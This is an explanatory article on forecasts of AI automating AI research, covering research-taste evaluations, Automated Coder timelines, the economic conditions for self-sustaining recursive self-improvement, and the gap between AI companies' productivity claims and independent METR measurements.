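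The measurement is also imprecise. TasteVal makes faster progress in taste more likely, but it doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's original estimate of about 8 ECI points per doubling, because the 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8.

The forecasters' own response was more modest. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Eli Lifland had raised his median for the speed of improvement in taste from 2.1 to 2.3, on the forecasting model's scale, after seeing early TasteVal results. Kokotajlo left his at 3. The project also began simulating the training of each new AI model. A software improvement doesn't make an AI researcher smarter until the laboratory has trained a model with it, and including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts now also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out delays from regulation or local opposition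 to data centres.

### When coding might be automated

In the AI Futures Model, research taste becomes decisive only after AI has taken over most coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the *Automated Coder* milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update.

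The August update added a simple way to estimate this date. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and its excess over 1 is assumed to grow exponentially:

uplift after t months = 1 + (U − 1) × 2^(t/d).

Kokotajlo put today's uplift U at 2, the doubling time d at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The excess uplift, U − 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, an Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

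The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of the range from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting there would require almost nine doublings and delay the date to spring 2030. METR believes the study's figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The project also estimated the date from AI companies' revenue and from METR's time horizons. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the same forecasters chose the parameters for all three, and the project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

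METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In most simulations, research output increases 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, even without fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. The author therefore expects extremely powerful AI in the 2030s even if the faster forecasts are wrong.

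### How strong the feedback is

Automating research would not by itself make progress accelerate indefinitely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, examines the conditions for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Better algorithms make models more capable, and those models help to find better algorithms. The acceleration depends on each round of this loop producing a larger improvement than the last.

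Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × increase in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

*Return to research* is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The economists assume both tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. Algorithmic progress is also measured on a logarithmic scale, where one unit adds about 6.5 ECI points, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5. The condition therefore requires each ECI point to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

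With a return of 1, research effort must double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles to maintain the pace of progress. If each ECI point adds 15% to research effort, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency provide the required increase.

To see how close AI is to this threshold, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher on the ECI. Studies at the start of that period had not shown a clear benefit from AI on engineering work. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speedup. Spread over 16 points, that is

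ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9% per point. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort only about 1.5 times, and the feedback would fade.

Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and faster engineering speeds up only part of the research. But the average may understate the current rate. The economists point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the company finds the agents increasingly useful.

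The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled each year, the return would be ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1, and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If research effort has been growing faster than that, as OpenAI's figure suggests, the threshold would be higher. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

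### Adding taste to the feedback loop

The economists propose a second way to estimate the effect of capability on research effort. If a laboratory spends a share S_K of its research budget on running AI researchers, each extra ECI point raises research effort by about γ × S_K, where γ measures how much more work the same inference compute does as models improve. They estimate γ at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at the top of that range, the laboratory would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI researchers for the loop to sustain itself.

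Jaffe and Sherburn add a second benefit, which is that a model with better taste learns more from the money spent on experiments. A doubling of the compute multiplier every 4.6 points is an increase of ln 2 ÷ 4.6 = 0.151 per point. If S_E is the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI, the condition becomes

γ × S_K + 0.151 × S_E > 0.154.

In a fully automated laboratory, where the two shares add up to 1, this holds for almost any split of the budget if γ is above about 0.21. But if a third of the spending still goes to human researchers and more than about 30% goes to experiments, it fails for every value of γ in the economists' range.

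Laboratories have recently looked more like the second case. According to estimates the economists cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. With those shares, the left-hand side would be at most about 0.11. The result also depends on TasteVal's uncertain estimate. At the slow end of its interval, the 0.151 becomes 0.079, and an automated laboratory that split its budget equally would need γ above 0.23. Finally, if γ already includes some of the benefit of better taste, the calculation counts that benefit twice.

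### Acceleration in only some kinds of research

A self-sustaining acceleration could still be narrow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes capabilities that help optimise algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. Models might improve rapidly at research that can be scored automatically but slowly at work that is hard to check. The paper forecasts that AI will help most where results are easy to verify, as in making inference faster, and less with new model architectures.

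The unimproved parts would then limit overall progress. Suppose training requires two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, the total would fall by only half. The economists call the result a *growth spurt*, in which progress accelerates until the other step accounts for most of the compute. Improvements to a single part can also run out. A GPU kernel that already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum speed can at most become twice as fast.

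Narrow progress could still spread to other areas. A system built to raise benchmark scores might, for instance, discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Higher revenue could also pay for more chips and data, which would relieve some of the bottlenecks, though this loop would be slower than the one in which better software speeds up further software progress. A software-only acceleration excludes such loops, but the AI Futures forecasters expect them to shorten some of the slower takeoffs.

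### Company measurements and outside evidence

The most optimistic timelines come from AI companies. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI repeated its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said it had already built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, so the intern doesn't have to choose which problems are worth solving.

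Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but the company used its own models to make the ratings. The table compares Anthropic's productivity measures with those of METR, which is independent of the companies.

| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | Anthropic | 80%, up from under 5% |
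| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | about 8 times the 2024 level |
| Staff estimates of their own speedup | Anthropic | about 4 times |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own speedup | METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Speedup of software developers | METR study | 1.04 to 1.2 times |

The first figure comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about Anthropic's report, and the others come from the economists' paper and the AI Futures Project. The groups differ, and Anthropic's staff had early access to stronger models, so some of the gap between the figures probably reflects a real difference in speedup. METR's survey also relies on people's impressions. Still, the most direct measurement gives by far the smallest speedup.

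The amount of code a company produces mainly shows how many candidates it can implement. A laboratory that writes eight times as much code can test more ideas if it has the compute, but it won't necessarily choose better ones. Independent tests provide more direct evidence about the quality of those choices. In TasteVal, the best model outperformed human experts on problems that could be scored quickly, but agents in InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations did poorly when they had to judge more of the work themselves.

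Ramez Naam, a critic of claims that an intelligence explosion has begun, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. OpenAI's October estimate that its agents completed far more tasks without help than in March is evidence against this, but it is also a company measurement and may not cover the tasks Naam had in mind. An outside evaluator could settle much of the disagreement by testing each new model on the same set of real tasks.

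Expert forecasts vary just as widely. In an August 2025 METR study cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while *superforecasters*, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, is much more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI). If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

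### What the forecasters disagree about

Part of the dispute over compute is about selection signals. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of useful experiments depends on x, which measures how small a test can be and still predict what will work at the frontier. They treat x as fixed. If AI systems learned to extrapolate from smaller tests, the same GPUs would support more experiments, and the compute bottleneck would ease even if labour could never replace an experiment. A laboratory could measure this ability by having models predict the hidden results of large training runs from small ones.

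For the taste-only singularity, the main question about selection signals is how quickly taste improves outside well-scored tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the compute multipliers of two models fell by similar proportions. This gives no sign that taste improves more slowly without a score, but two models and four tasks are too few to show much about a trend. TasteVal also doesn't cover the choice of problems, where the signal is weakest.

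Even with perfect selection, other disagreements would remain about compute, including what share of the budget must go to experiments and how much research can happen in parallel. A million copies of an AI can't simultaneously run experiments that depend on one another's results. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that such limits could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research and development.

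Forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress in the models. TasteVal's fast trend covers only ten months, and the estimates of coding uplift cover a similarly short period. Results from new models will show fairly soon whether either trend continues. Learning whether a higher ECI score leads to better research will take longer, because it requires measuring research output as well as the models.

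Some disagreements are about definitions. Whitfill and Cunningham found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for development without humans. By the first definition, it has already begun. Forecast dates for different milestones also aren't directly comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so OpenAI could have its automated AI researcher in March 2028 even if the panel is right about 2050.
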